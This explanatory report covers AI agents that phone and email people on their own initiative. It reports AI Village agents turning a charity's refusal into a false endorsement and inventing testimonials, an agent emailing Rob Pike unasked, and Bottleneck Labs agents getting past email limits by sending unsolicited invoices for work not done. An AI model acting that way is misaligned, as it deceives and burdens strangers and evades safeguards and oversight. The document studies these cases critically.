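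The bet remains open. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks in 2025, and perhaps none. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, agreed that no system had solved four, but thought AI might be able to pass the reading task. In January 2025, only 54 people had made forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, and they gave Marcus an 83% chance.

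All of these judgements predate the models of 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game environments, at a cost of about $26,000. The environments are simpler than most commercial video games, so the score does not settle whether the fourth task has been met, but the cost is far below the bet's allowance.

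Some later predictions specify details that Marcus and Brundage left to their judges. In Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, two people have bet $1,000 on the answer. Three judges, agreed beforehand, will review the top 20 AI papers of December 2026. For each paper, they will ask whether a person gave an agent a single high-level goal and the agent did the rest, from reading the literature onwards. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicts that an AI with no special training for the game and only a generic scaffold will play *Pokémon* or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old.

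### Tightening "an AI agent phones someone"

The same method works for a phone call. "An AI agent phones someone" is a poor milestone, because a clinic's automatic reminder system would arguably meet it. A better version needs answers to at least seven questions. The table gives one set of answers for the bakery that paid an oven-repair firm but has no invoice.

| Question | Answer in this version | What could pass with a looser answer |
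|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The owner asks the agent to complete the month's accounts, and says nothing about calls | A system that an engineer built to ring repair firms |
| Who decided to call? | The agent | An agent whose owner told it to ring the firm |
| Who supplied the number and the account? | The owner provides a phone account in advance, and the agent finds the number | An agent that dials a number its owner typed in |
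| How much did a human help? | Nobody on the owner's or developer's side steps in after the request | An agent whose owner suggests what to say during the call |
| What outcome counts? | The agent says it is an AI, and the firm sends the correct invoice | A call that reaches an answering machine |
| How many attempts are allowed? | One for each of 20 missing invoices from different firms, with every result published | The best of 50 calls |
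| What record proves it? | The agent's standing instructions, its full log, a recording of the call and the invoice | A video clip that the developer chose |

Some of these answers are debatable. A stricter version would require the agent to open its own phone account, but it might then fail because a phone company asked for a passport, and we would learn little about its abilities.

Suppose the agent notices the missing invoice, finds the firm's phone number and calls. The firm's bookkeeper emails the invoice that afternoon. This attempt meets the milestone as worded.

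Now suppose the judges find a line in the agent's standing instructions that tells it to phone any supplier whose invoice is missing. The agent fails, even though the recording is the same, because its owner or developer had already decided on the call. It also fails if the instructions contain no such line but the owner looked up the number after the agent's search failed. If the bookkeeper has a friendly conversation with the agent but never sends the invoice, the agent fails, although it would pass a version that counted conversations. The OpenClaw agent that rang the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard would easily meet the original wording, but it would fail this one at the second question because Béchard had asked for the call.

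If the oven-repair firm lets customers download invoices from its website, a sensible agent will do that instead of calling. A milestone that gives credit only for a call would then reward an agent for bothering someone unnecessarily. The organisers could avoid this by choosing firms that provide invoices only to customers who phone, without telling the agent that a call is required. They should also ask the firms' permission, which makes the test a little less realistic but spares people unwanted calls.

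### How much one success shows

The number of attempts matters more than it may seem to. Suppose an agent gets the invoice with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is then *p*ⁿ. To find a 95% lower bound on *p*, statisticians look for the value at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

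Any lower success rate would make the perfect run even more of a surprise.

| Successes in a row, with no failures | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

An agent that fails 19 times out of 20 can succeed once, so a robot that assembled a single Ferrari might not be reliable. A score of 20 out of 20 on the mathematics task in the Marcus and Brundage bet would be fairly strong evidence of reliability. One success can still be enough to show that something is possible. For example, a proof that passes a computer's check is correct no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

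The calculation assumes that the organisers report every attempt. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time and its developer tries 50 calls, there is a 92% chance that at least one will work, and the developer can publish only that one. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are reasonably independent. Twenty calls to the same helpful bookkeeper would mostly show that the agent can deal with that bookkeeper.

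A perfect score is a harsh requirement for phone calls, because a firm may have closed or may refuse to talk to an AI. With 19 successes out of 20, the lower bound on the success rate falls from 86% to 78%. The organisers could instead give a human bookkeeper a similar set of missing invoices and require the agent to do about as well.

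## Can AI agents phone people, and do they do so unprompted?

AI agents can phone people. By November 2026, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI company all offered Americans an assistant that could call a business, wait on hold and talk to whoever answered. None of the three has published how often its calls succeed. Unprompted calls are much harder to find, and the evidence for the best-known example, by an OpenClaw agent named Henry, comes almost entirely from what its owner wrote online.

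### How an AI phone call works

For a phone call, the scaffold has to supply a phone line and a voice. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table for four. It has to:

1. Get a line. The scaffold needs an account with a phone service and a number to call from. Bland, a company that connects AI agents to the phone network, charges $29.99 a month for a plan that includes a US number. An agent on this plan can make one call at a time, for up to an hour.
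2. Reach a person. The agent may have to work through a menu by pressing keys or speaking, and then wait on hold. It must notice when a person comes on the line, without mistaking a recorded announcement for one. Google phones some businesses in advance to map their menus.
3. Listen. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, often with a noisy restaurant in the background.
4. Choose a reply. The model works from the user's request and the conversation so far.
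5. Speak. Speech synthesis turns the reply into a voice.
6. Check the result. The agent needs some reason to believe that the restaurant has actually recorded the booking.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the conversation ends. Some newer models take in and produce sound directly, which saves time and lets them respond to tone of voice.

A phone agent has little time to reply because people answer each other quickly. Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared ten languages in 2009 and found that the average gap between a question and its answer was about 0.2 seconds. Suppose a simple agent waits for half a second of silence before it treats the other person as finished. If it then needs 0.2 seconds to complete the transcript, 0.4 to begin a reply and 0.2 to start speaking, the gap is 1.3 seconds, more than six times the human average. The other person may say "Hello?" just as the agent starts to talk.

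A shorter wait would help, but the agent would interrupt a receptionist who paused to look at the bookings. People avoid this problem by using words and intonation to predict when a sentence will end, and a good phone agent has to do something similar.

Even a fast system has trouble with "mm-hmm". Suppose the agent says, "I'd like a table for four on Friday, at seven if possible", and the receptionist murmurs "mm-hmm" after "Friday" to show that she is listening. If the agent treats every sound as an interruption, it will stop mid-sentence and wait for her to continue, while she waits for the time. If it takes the sound as "yes", it may conclude that she has accepted the booking before it has mentioned seven o'clock. Ignoring every "mm-hmm" doesn't work either, because the same sound is a real answer if the agent has just asked whether Friday is free. The agent has to work out the meaning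 from context while it is still talking.

Independent researchers have begun to measure these skills. In 2025, Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues released Full-Duplex-Bench, a formal benchmark that tests whether a speech model stays quiet during a pause, takes its turn promptly and copes with interruptions. A second version added short acknowledgements, such as "mm-hmm", from the listener while the model is speaking. The benchmark plays prepared audio to a model, so it can compare models fairly, but a good score does not show that an agent can book a table at a busy restaurant.

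Users can easily forget to check whether a call achieved what they wanted. Meta's agent gives the user a transcript and a summary after each call, and the transcript is good evidence of what each side said. But a receptionist can say "you're all set" and forget to write the booking down, or the agent can agree to Friday the 12th when its user meant the 19th. A confirmation by text or email is better evidence. If the call was about a bill, only the next bill can confirm the result. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) recommends getting the final agreement in writing and checking the charges yourself.

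### Google Duplex

In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, the first AI phone agent to attract wide attention. In a recorded call to a hair salon, the receptionist asked for a moment to look, and Duplex replied "mm-hmm". The audience laughed because the reply sounded so human. Saying "mm-hmm" is probably easier for a system than interpreting someone else's, since it can choose when to say it.

Yaniv Leviathan and Yossi Matias of Google explained at the time that Duplex could hold a natural conversation only in areas for which they had trained it extensively, which were restaurant bookings, hair appointments and questions about holiday opening hours. To keep up with the pace of human conversation, Duplex used a faster and less accurate model for simple exchanges, such as replying to "Hello?".

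Duplex was also designed to alert a human operator when it recognised that it could not finish a call. In May 2019 Google told the New York Times that people placed about 25% of the calls themselves and stepped in during about 15% of the rest. On these figures, the software handled about 64% of calls (0.75 × 0.85) without an operator, though some of those calls may still have failed. The newspaper's reporters made four successful bookings through Duplex, but people made three of the calls.

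The salon's receptionist had no way of knowing that she was talking to a machine. After criticism, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

Google later released smaller tools for people who make their own calls. One, from 2024, waits on hold and alerts the user when a representative answers, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). Another shows the options in a phone menu as text.

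### Gemini, Muse and Grok Bot

Google returned to full calls in September 2026, with what it described as an early experiment for owners of its Pixel 11 phone. Its assistant, Gemini, calls from the user's own number and can place orders, make appointments and reservations, and ask whether a shop has a product in stock. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Google extended the feature to the Pixel 10 in November.

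Meta launched Muse, an agent that sends emails, shops and books travel, on 8 September 2026. Employees had been testing its phone calls since August, and Meta offered calling to a growing number of users after the launch. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* that the company released calling to paying subscribers on 12 November. Subscriptions start at $20 a month.

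Elon Musk announced a calling feature for Grok Bot, made by SpaceX's AI company, on 25 October, and it became widely available in early November. At first the calls came from temporary numbers. By 4 December they could come from the user's own verified number, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*.

| Agent | Whom it may call | What the user does first | Does it identify itself as an AI? | Success or hang-up rate |
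|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Businesses | Asks for the call | Yes | None published |
| Muse | US businesses | Asks for the call | On at least some calls | None published; a Meta executive told staff it was below the 95–98% that human callers could reach |
| Grok Bot | US businesses, and individuals who have consented | Approves each call before it starts | Yes, and the user cannot turn this off | None published |

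Gemini and Grok Bot both show the user a live transcript and let the user take over. Google is exploring calls to friends and family, but for now Grok Bot is the only one of the three that is allowed to call private individuals. Grok Bot's terms require the person's permission and ban marketing calls, mass calling and calls to emergency services. They also make the user the "caller of record", so the user has to make sure the person has agreed.

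A user who approves a call to a cable company may still object if the agent accepts a two-year contract. In the most detailed success story for Grok Bot, the user approved both the call and the terms. On 3 November Peter Yang, who makes videos about technology, posted a recording of the agent negotiating his Comcast internet bill. By his account, the call took about 25 minutes. The agent turned down three offers of extra services, used a competitor's price to bargain, and asked for Yang's consent before accepting the final terms. Yang said he would save nearly $500 a year and get a faster connection.

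This goes well beyond Duplex. Current models need no special training for internet bills, and the Comcast representative was trying to sell Yang more, whereas a restaurant usually wants the booking. But the savings are self-reported, and people are more likely to post about successful calls than failed ones. Similarly, Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, wrote that Muse got through a phone menu, waited on hold and resolved a problem with a customer service representative (Koebler, 2026, *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*). Both posts show that such calls are possible, but not how often they succeed.

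### When Meta used human callers

Meta's internal messages are the closest available evidence of a success rate for any of these products. *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report, describes September posts in which employees discussed problems with the calls. One employee had asked Muse to ring his insurance company and complained that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". To get around such problems, Meta let Muse pass calls to human contractors and turned this feature on for half of its employees.

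According to a vice president in Meta's AI unit, some tests indicated that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, compared with a "lower percentage" for the AI. She didn't give the AI's rate, so the gap could be small or large. The post also doesn't explain what counted as a success or how many calls the tests included.

The human figure is still useful. If contractors complete at least 95% of the calls, then at most 5% of the errands are impossible, for example because the business has closed. If the AI gets similar errands, most of its additional failures must come from something it does badly or from the way people react to it. A hang-up after the agent's first sentence is little evidence of its general capability, whereas misunderstanding an insurer's questions shows that it lacks an ability. A single success rate would combine both kinds of failure, so a company's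 results would be more informative if it reported hang-ups separately.

The trial also revealed a new way for an app to pass a phone milestone without the ability being tested, by having a person make the call. The user asked the app to phone a business and received a transcript, just as if the AI had spoken. Koebler found that some employees learned only after the call that a person had made it. Anyone judging such a call would therefore need evidence of who spoke, as well as a recording.

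Employees worried that using human callers would expose private details to a call centre. One employee, who had asked Muse to negotiate his cable bill, found in the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. Meta apologised and withdrew the human callers for the time being. A spokesman told Reuters that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive", and that Meta would release the feature only when it was ready and with proper disclosures. It is unclear whether people make any of the calls in the paid version.

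Meta's earlier assistant M, which Facebook began testing in 2015, also relied on humans and never automated more than about 30% of its work, according to *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). Facebook closed it in 2018. M handled many kinds of request, so this figure is not directly comparable with the one for Duplex.

Incoming calls are easier for an AI than outgoing ones. In an August 2026 post, SpaceX claimed that its Grok Voice resolves more than 15,000 support and sales calls a day for Starlink, its satellite internet service (reprinted in 24/7 Wall St., *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale*, 2026). The company did not define "resolves", but a system that handled speech badly could hardly manage this many calls. Starlink's customers have chosen to ring and want something from the company, and the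 system can ship a replacement dish itself. An agent that rings an insurer has none of these advantages. This suggests that persuading a stranger to cooperate is now harder for an agent than holding a conversation.

### Who decides to call?

Gemini, Muse and Grok Bot can all make phone calls on a user's behalf. Users have to ask Gemini or Muse to make a call, and they have to approve any call by Grok Bot. If Grok Bot suggested calling a dentist to check whether the practice accepted the user's insurance, the user would still decide whether to allow the call.

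Other services offer similar controls to people who assemble their own agents. Claude can make calls through outside services such as AgentPhone. AI Rudder sells a service called CALL-E for ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw agents, and promises that it asks the user before every call, according to a press release published by Thailand Business News as *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026). But someone who runs OpenClaw on their own computer can connect it to an ordinary phone service and leave out the approval step. If agents are making calls that nobody requested, the calls most likely come from setups like this.

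### The call from Henry

In January 2026 Alex Finn, founder of the AI content platform Creator Buddy, announced that his OpenClaw agent, Henry, had phoned him without being asked. Finn wrote that Henry had obtained a phone number overnight from Twilio, which sells phone services to software developers, connected it to ChatGPT's voice service, and waited for him to wake up before calling. "He now won't stop calling me," Finn added, according to NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling*, and he asked whether people could now "officially call this AGI".

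Finn also posted a video in which he talks to Henry by phone and tells it to open YouTube on his computer, which it does. The video is evidence that the phone connection worked, but it doesn't show what happened overnight or what Finn had told Henry beforehand.

The story changed in retelling. In Finn's version, as reported by NDTV, Henry waited until Finn was awake to call, and no reason for the call is stated. In a retelling on the personal blog Expatriotic, the call wakes Finn up and Henry's greeting suggests a motive, "Good morning, Alex. I'm ready to work." NDTV used the phrase "goes rogue" in its headline, although the agent had phoned its owner and then followed his instructions. Both accounts trace back to Finn's own posts, so neither adds independent evidence about the night before.

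Expatriotic calls the episode "most likely staged". It gives no specific evidence, but mentions reports that people had faked posts on Moltbook, the social network for agents, to make OpenClaw look more capable. Finn's business also benefits from attention. These are reasons to want better evidence, but they don't show that he invented anything. One sceptic who replied to Finn accepted that the call could have happened but disputed what it meant, attributing it to "automation + permissions + persistence".

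That explanation is plausible. An OpenClaw agent could produce such a call as follows:

1. During the day, the owner tells the agent to work overnight on anything that would make them more productive, or mentions that it would be nice to talk instead of typing. The agent saves this in its memory file.
2. At two in the morning, a heartbeat wakes the agent. The model reads its checklist and memory, and decides that a voice connection would be a useful project.
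3. The agent opens an account with a phone company, or finds the login details for an existing one, and gets a number.
4. It writes a short program that connects the number to a voice service, and tests it.
5. It adds a line to its checklist to call the owner after eight o'clock.
6. The first heartbeat after eight wakes the agent again. The model reads the new line and places the call.

The log would show that each step followed from a stored instruction or a timer, although to the owner the agent seems to have had an idea overnight and waited until morning to be polite. The choice in step 2 still isn't trivial, since the model could have picked many other projects, but the owner would have asked for a project of some kind.

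Step 3 is the least convincing part of any account in which Henry did everything overnight. Phone companies ask for payment details and often proof of identity. In *PhoneZero Operator*, Bryan's instructions for a Grok Bot that makes calls, the agent hands the computer to a person for passwords, security codes, identity documents and payment. Muse cannot finish signing up for Bland's phone plan alone either, because it has no way to pay. Henry would have needed a saved payment card or an existing account, along with access to any security codes. This is quite possible, since OpenClaw owners often give their agents very broad access to their computers, but it would mean that Finn had done part of the work in advance, perhaps for another purpose.

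The rest of the technical work is easier to believe, because the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard's agent did much the same at about the same time. Béchard had asked for his call, so the main question about Henry is whether Finn had asked for something similar. Henry's instruction and memory files from the previous evening would largely answer this. A line such as "find a way to call me" would make the call delegated, while files containing only unrelated work would make it self-initiated. An instruction such as "surprise me with something useful" would put it between the two.

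The OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos*, a study from the same period, also had a heartbeat, but they rarely or never used it to pursue plans of their own. This makes a completely spontaneous call seem unlikely, though it does not rule out Finn's account, since Henry may have had more encouraging instructions or a different model.

If everything happened as Finn described, Henry carried out a fairly long technical project without supervision and chose a way of reaching its owner that he had not suggested. That would have been impressive in January 2026, but it would not have been evidence of AGI, because the call itself was very easy. Henry rang the person most likely to welcome it, with no menu to get through and nobody to persuade. If it really wouldn't stop calling, it also couldn't tell when a call was unwelcome, which any assistant needs to be able to do. Luna, an agent that interviewed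 job applicants by phone while running a shop, came closer to the kind of contact that would matter, because the applicants were strangers and the shop needed staff.

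## What happens when AI agents email strangers?

AI agents email strangers on their own initiative, and the evidence for this is much better than for phone calls. The AI Village project and Bottleneck Labs, which runs experiments on AI agents, both gave agents broad goals and real email accounts, then published logs of the agents' actions. Together, the agents sent thousands of messages. Very few led to anything the agents could use, and many annoyed their recipients.

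Cold outreach means calling or messaging people who have no prior relationship with the sender and did not ask to be contacted. An agent fully controls whether it sends a cold email, but has less control over each later stage. The email arrives only if the address exists and no spam filter stops it. The recipient may then reply, the reply may be useful to the sender, and the recipient may be glad to have received the email.

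### Charities and games journalists

Sage, a nonprofit, runs AI Village as a public experiment. It began in April 2025 with four agents, each with its own computer, who shared a group chat and the goal of raising money for charity. By the time Asterisk published *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had 27 agents. The organisers give every agent a Google account, which includes email, and usually set a new goal each week. According to AI Village's June 2026 FAQ, they then send perhaps one to four messages a week to steer the agents.

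Two of the goals in 2025 led to mass email. The first was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool to check whether people were eligible for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. The second was to create a popular daily puzzle game, which the agents advertised to games journalists and podcast hosts.

Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails for these goals, according to Tekofsky's post *What Do We Tell the Humans?* on the project's site. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. An earlier version of the post gave 300 as the number sent, and some accounts still repeat it.

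Only one charity, Heifer International, replied. Two of its representatives wrote separately to turn the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined, but also that the reply "validated" the tool. The claim became more exaggerated from email to email. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the refusal it received, but it later told other charities that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Its memory file contained both the refusal and the other agent's claim.

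The emails about the game also contained made-up claims, including testimonials from teachers who did not exist. Most of the agents were accurate at first but began making false claims after five to ten messages. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the models' reasoning. An agent that mistakes a refusal for an endorsement will also report its outreach as a success, so someone other than the agent has to read the replies.

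Among the other models, GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar exaggerations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones, and OpenAI's o3 sent none. All these models are now old, and seven emails are too few to say much about any of them.

### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

On 25 December 2025, AI Village's goal was "Do random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers, including Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go and UTF-8, the most widely used text encoding on the internet.

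The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the episode from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025). He found that the agent got Pike's address from the public record of a change to Go's code. Over about six minutes it typed the address, a subject line and six paragraphs of praise, then clicked send. It checked that its sent folder had grown from 58 to 59 messages, declared its third act of kindness complete and began looking for a fourth recipient.

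Pike wrote on the social network Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been this angry. Much of his anger was about the AI industry's use of resources and its effect on society, so a better-written email would probably not have helped.

Unlike Alex Finn's story about Henry, the log shows clearly that the agent initiated the contact itself. The organisers chose the goal, but the agent chose Pike, found his address and decided to write to him. It then treated the act of kindness as a success after checking only that the email had been sent, not whether it had done Pike any good.

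Willison found the experiment interesting, but objected to it "wasting the time of people in the real world" who had no part in it. He considered the errors in the charity emails irrelevant, because agents will obviously make mistakes. He thought a person should have reviewed each message before it went to a stranger, and that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also disliked the signature, "Claude Opus 4.5", because some readers blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the email.

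Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that researchers can only learn how well agents run a shop or organise an event if the agents have some contact with the outside world. He thought the emails had wasted very little time. But he accepted that the team should probably have acted sooner, when the agents first wrote to charities, and said it had now told them not to send unsolicited email. Willison at first thought it would have been better to take away the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could register for free email elsewhere.

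The organisers later went further by requiring agents to submit the recipient and text of any first contact to a person, who approves it only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. Agents may still answer people who write to them first. AI Village says the team introduced the rule because agents often overestimated how much their messages would help people, or didn't consider it at all.

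This gives Willison most of what he wanted, though Binksmith was also right that agents can have worthwhile dealings with outsiders. *My pitch for the AI Village* reports that 23 people came to an event the agents organised in a park in June 2025. Schiavo describes in *PRIMARY HOPE* how she saw a public post about the event and offered to help because it sounded interesting. She could easily have ignored the post, whereas Pike had to deal with a message in his own inbox.

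### Two trials with real money

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent a more conventional goal, which was to grow a business as much as possible. The agent, called Saul, ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and controlled a small iPhone app for 24 hours. It had a computer, an email account and $350, according to Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*.

Saul had trouble advertising the app. Technical barriers kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying advertisements through Apple and Meta, so it repeatedly emailed people who had signed up to test the app. It also spent $99.50 on a campaign for 50 paid testers that included an incentive to buy the product, which meant the company would have been paying its own customers. By the end of the day the app had grown from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue. The headline loss of $447 is much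 larger than the fall in Saul's balance, presumably because it includes the cost of running the model.

One exchange went well. Saul asked Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, whether it could mention the app on the group's forum. Roberts agreed within a few hours. When a bot check stopped Saul from posting, Saul asked Roberts to post on its behalf, and he agreed again. Saul had found someone with a reason to be interested and, as a considerate person would, asked for permission first.

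Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a second, larger trial. Seven agents, each running on a different model, had 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Each started with $300, a computer, an email address, a bank account and an account with the payment company Stripe.

| Measure | Result for all seven agents |
|---|---|
| Emails sent | 2,797 |
| Unsolicited invoices | $12,431, all later voided |
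| Genuine visitors to the agents' businesses | 11 |
| Customers | 0 |
| Revenue | $0, leaving out $5 that one agent paid itself |
| Money spent by the agents | About $360 |
| Cost of running the models | About $2,800 |

Quinn, an agent that ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, accounted for nearly all of the invoiced money. It wrote free reports on the quality of people's published code, emailed them to the code's owners and advertised a more detailed version for a fee. It soon reached its email provider's limit on outgoing messages, so it paid for a second service and sent another 113 emails before that service blocked it too.

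Quinn then noticed that Stripe emails invoices to customers from its own system, so an invoice would reach people Quinn could no longer email. In its reasoning, Quinn considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but concluded that it was a legitimate sales message because the recipients had already received a free report. It sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each, totaling $12,350, for detailed work that nobody had ordered and that it had not done. Another agent, Hawk, which ran on Grok 4.5, reached its own email limit and used the same method to bill a further $81.

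The email services' limits exist partly to stop unwanted mass email, but Quinn treated them as a delivery problem. Its solution of sending unexpected $49 invoices was worse than sending more email, because a busy bookkeeper might pay one without checking it. The trial would then have recorded revenue, although the agent had met its goal only in a technical sense.

Hawk's main business was rewriting CVs. It collected the addresses of people who had posted in a "Who wants to be hired?" discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Bottleneck Labs reports about 780 addresses from "threads" in its summary, but 373 from one thread in its detailed account. Both figures could be right if Hawk used more than one thread, or the difference may be an error. These figures and the 2,797 emails don't show how many people were affected, because some people received several emails. One job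 seeker complained publicly of getting about three a day.

Bottleneck Labs recorded every step the agents took, but it stopped Quinn's run only after recipients wrote to complain. It also stopped Hawk's run after learning of the problem. Detailed logs are useful for working out later what happened, but they didn't protect anyone while the agents were running.

At least one person, the programmer Vinh Nguyen, accepted Quinn's offer of a free code check in exchange for a post about the service, and wrote that he found it useful. The other agents were often less active. Saul, which took part again with a new business, sent 20 messages, got no response and tried other methods. An agent running on Meta's Muse was idle for more than 40 of its 72 hours.

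### Letters to experts

Other agents have written to people who study AI. In February 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, received an email about his work on whether AI can be conscious. The sender introduced itself as Aris, a Claude Sonnet agent with a lasting memory, according to Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*. A Stanford student had let it pursue its own research when it had nothing else to do. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* that Shevlin was intrigued enough to answer, but Aris had by then used up its computing budget, and the conversation ended almost at once.

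flyingpenguin's *Cambridge Philosopher Says Anthropic Sent Russell's Teapot to His Inbox* objected that Shevlin's only evidence of an AI sender was the email's own claim. The reports about the student make an AI sender more likely, but it is still unclear how closely the student's instructions shaped the email.

By September, such emails were no longer unusual. An agent asked Cameron Berg to discuss his published study on whether AI models consider themselves conscious, according to nra.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta apziņas pētnieki saņem dīvainus e-pastus no mākslīgā intelekta* (2026), a Latvian summary of a New York Times report. The science writer John Horgan heard from an agent called Wren and titled his response *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*. Another agent, which described itself as a journalist, wrote to the philosopher Toby Ord to ask about the emails that other agents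 were sending to researchers.

The security expert Bruce Schneier published two such emails on his blog that month. The first agent's stated goal was to turn $4.75 into $10 within 24 hours, without claiming to be human if anyone sincerely asked. Its email, reproduced in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, listed the obstacles it had met. Identity checks had not stopped it once in 20 hours, because other barriers had stopped it first, such as puzzles meant to block bots and rules against new accounts. The second agent had surveyed sign-up forms on a network of discussion sites. Of 257 sites that required an application, it found eight with instructions designed to catch AI systems.

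Schneier called the emails "vaguely coherent". When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an autonomous agent, Schneier replied that this was possible, though both emails read like AI writing. Several other readers found the first email's observations interesting, and one asked to see more. The agents asked only for attention, which they got because Schneier chose to publish their work.

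On a platform called iLands, users create AI agents that spend a computing budget with every action and can earn more by selling services. The agents emailed journalists, lawyers and academics with offers such as checking the facts in an article for $20. The writer Ernie Smith reported in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he got more than a dozen pitches in three days. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, said he had received about 40 in a week (Koebler, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, 2026). Most mentioned his research on AI consciousness and then asked for money in some way.

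Sales seem to have been poor. An agent called Yun wrote that it had received no orders in 26 days (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*). Yun also wrote that it had not pitched to one publication because that publication had a policy against AI-written work, so at least one of these agents paid some attention to what recipients wanted. Kudzu, an agent apparently running on somebody's laptop, reported earning $0 after its creator had spent $147.17 on computing (Koebler, 2026, *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*).

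Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo and said that neither the platform nor any person had directed the emails. This is plausible, because agents can produce such a flood without coordinating. Suppose 400 agents each decide to email one expert on AI consciousness, and their web searches all turn up the same ten names. Each expert then gets 40 emails on average. Tang added an unsubscribe link and said the company was working on ways to stop its agents from all writing to the same person.

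A relevant message may also take more of the recipient's time than an obviously useless one. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes an unsolicited iLands email that made a specific criticism of his publishing software before offering a paid report. He could not dismiss it after half a sentence, as he would an ordinary advertisement.

### Five hundred text messages

In January 2026, the software engineer Chris Boyd set up an OpenClaw agent to send him a daily news summary, then connected it to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to other people in his contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

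The cause is unclear. Boyd blamed badly made software, and a fault in the scaffold could have produced the same flood of messages without the model choosing to contact anyone. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, replied that the program was unfinished and meant for technically skilled users who understood the risks. The case is weak evidence about whether agents act on their own initiative, but it shows how far an error can spread once an agent has access to a person's contacts. The messages would have appeared to come from Boyd's own account, or at least from something he had set up, so his friends had more reason to read them than an email from a stranger.

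### From sent to welcome

| Case | Sent | Delivered | Answered | Useful to the sender | Welcome to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, charities and games | About 300 attempts | A few dozen | Two refusals from one charity | No | No sign of it |
| AI Village, Rob Pike | 1 | 1 | An angry public post | No | No |
| Bottleneck Labs, first trial | No total published | No total published | Roberts agreed to help | Possibly, through his forum | Apparently, in his case |
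| Bottleneck Labs, second trial | 2,797 | No total published | Complaints, and one exchange of a free report for a post | A little publicity, no revenue | Yes for Nguyen, no for those who complained |
| Agents to Schneier | 2 | 2 | He published both | Publicity | Hard to tell |
| Aris to Shevlin | 1 | 1 | Yes | No, its budget ran out | Apparently |
| iLands agents to Sebo | About 40 | About 40 | No reply reported | No known sale | Probably not, for most |
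| Boyd's agent | More than 500 | More than 500 | No reply reported | No | No |

These cases are not a fair sample. An agent that wrote to the right supplier and got an invoice would not make the news, and people angered by an email are more likely to post about it than people who found it useful. The two sets of published logs are less affected because the organisers reported complete runs, including unsuccessful ones.

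Even there, the lack of sales is weaker evidence than it looks, because cold email from people rarely sells anything either. Suppose a competent human makes one sale for every 1,000 cold emails. Agents whose emails were just as good would have about a 6% chance (0.999²⁷⁹⁷) of making no sales from 2,797 emails. The chance would be higher if many of the emails went to the same people. Bottleneck Labs did not give human sellers the same money and time, so its trials cannot show whether the agents did worse than people would have.

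The agents' treatment of recipients is more revealing. They wrote fluently, but they emailed a job seeker three times a day and billed a stranger for work they had not done, which few competent salespeople would do.

### Why so many goals ended in email

Goals as different as helping the poor, being kind and making money all require something from other people, and email was often the easiest way for the agents to reach them. The organisers had given the agents email accounts, while social networks and advertising services turned them away. The first agent that wrote to Schneier could not register on many sites, but other mail servers accepted six of its seven messages. Email is not completely open to agents either, since the second agent had more trouble and needed an outside service to deliver its messages.

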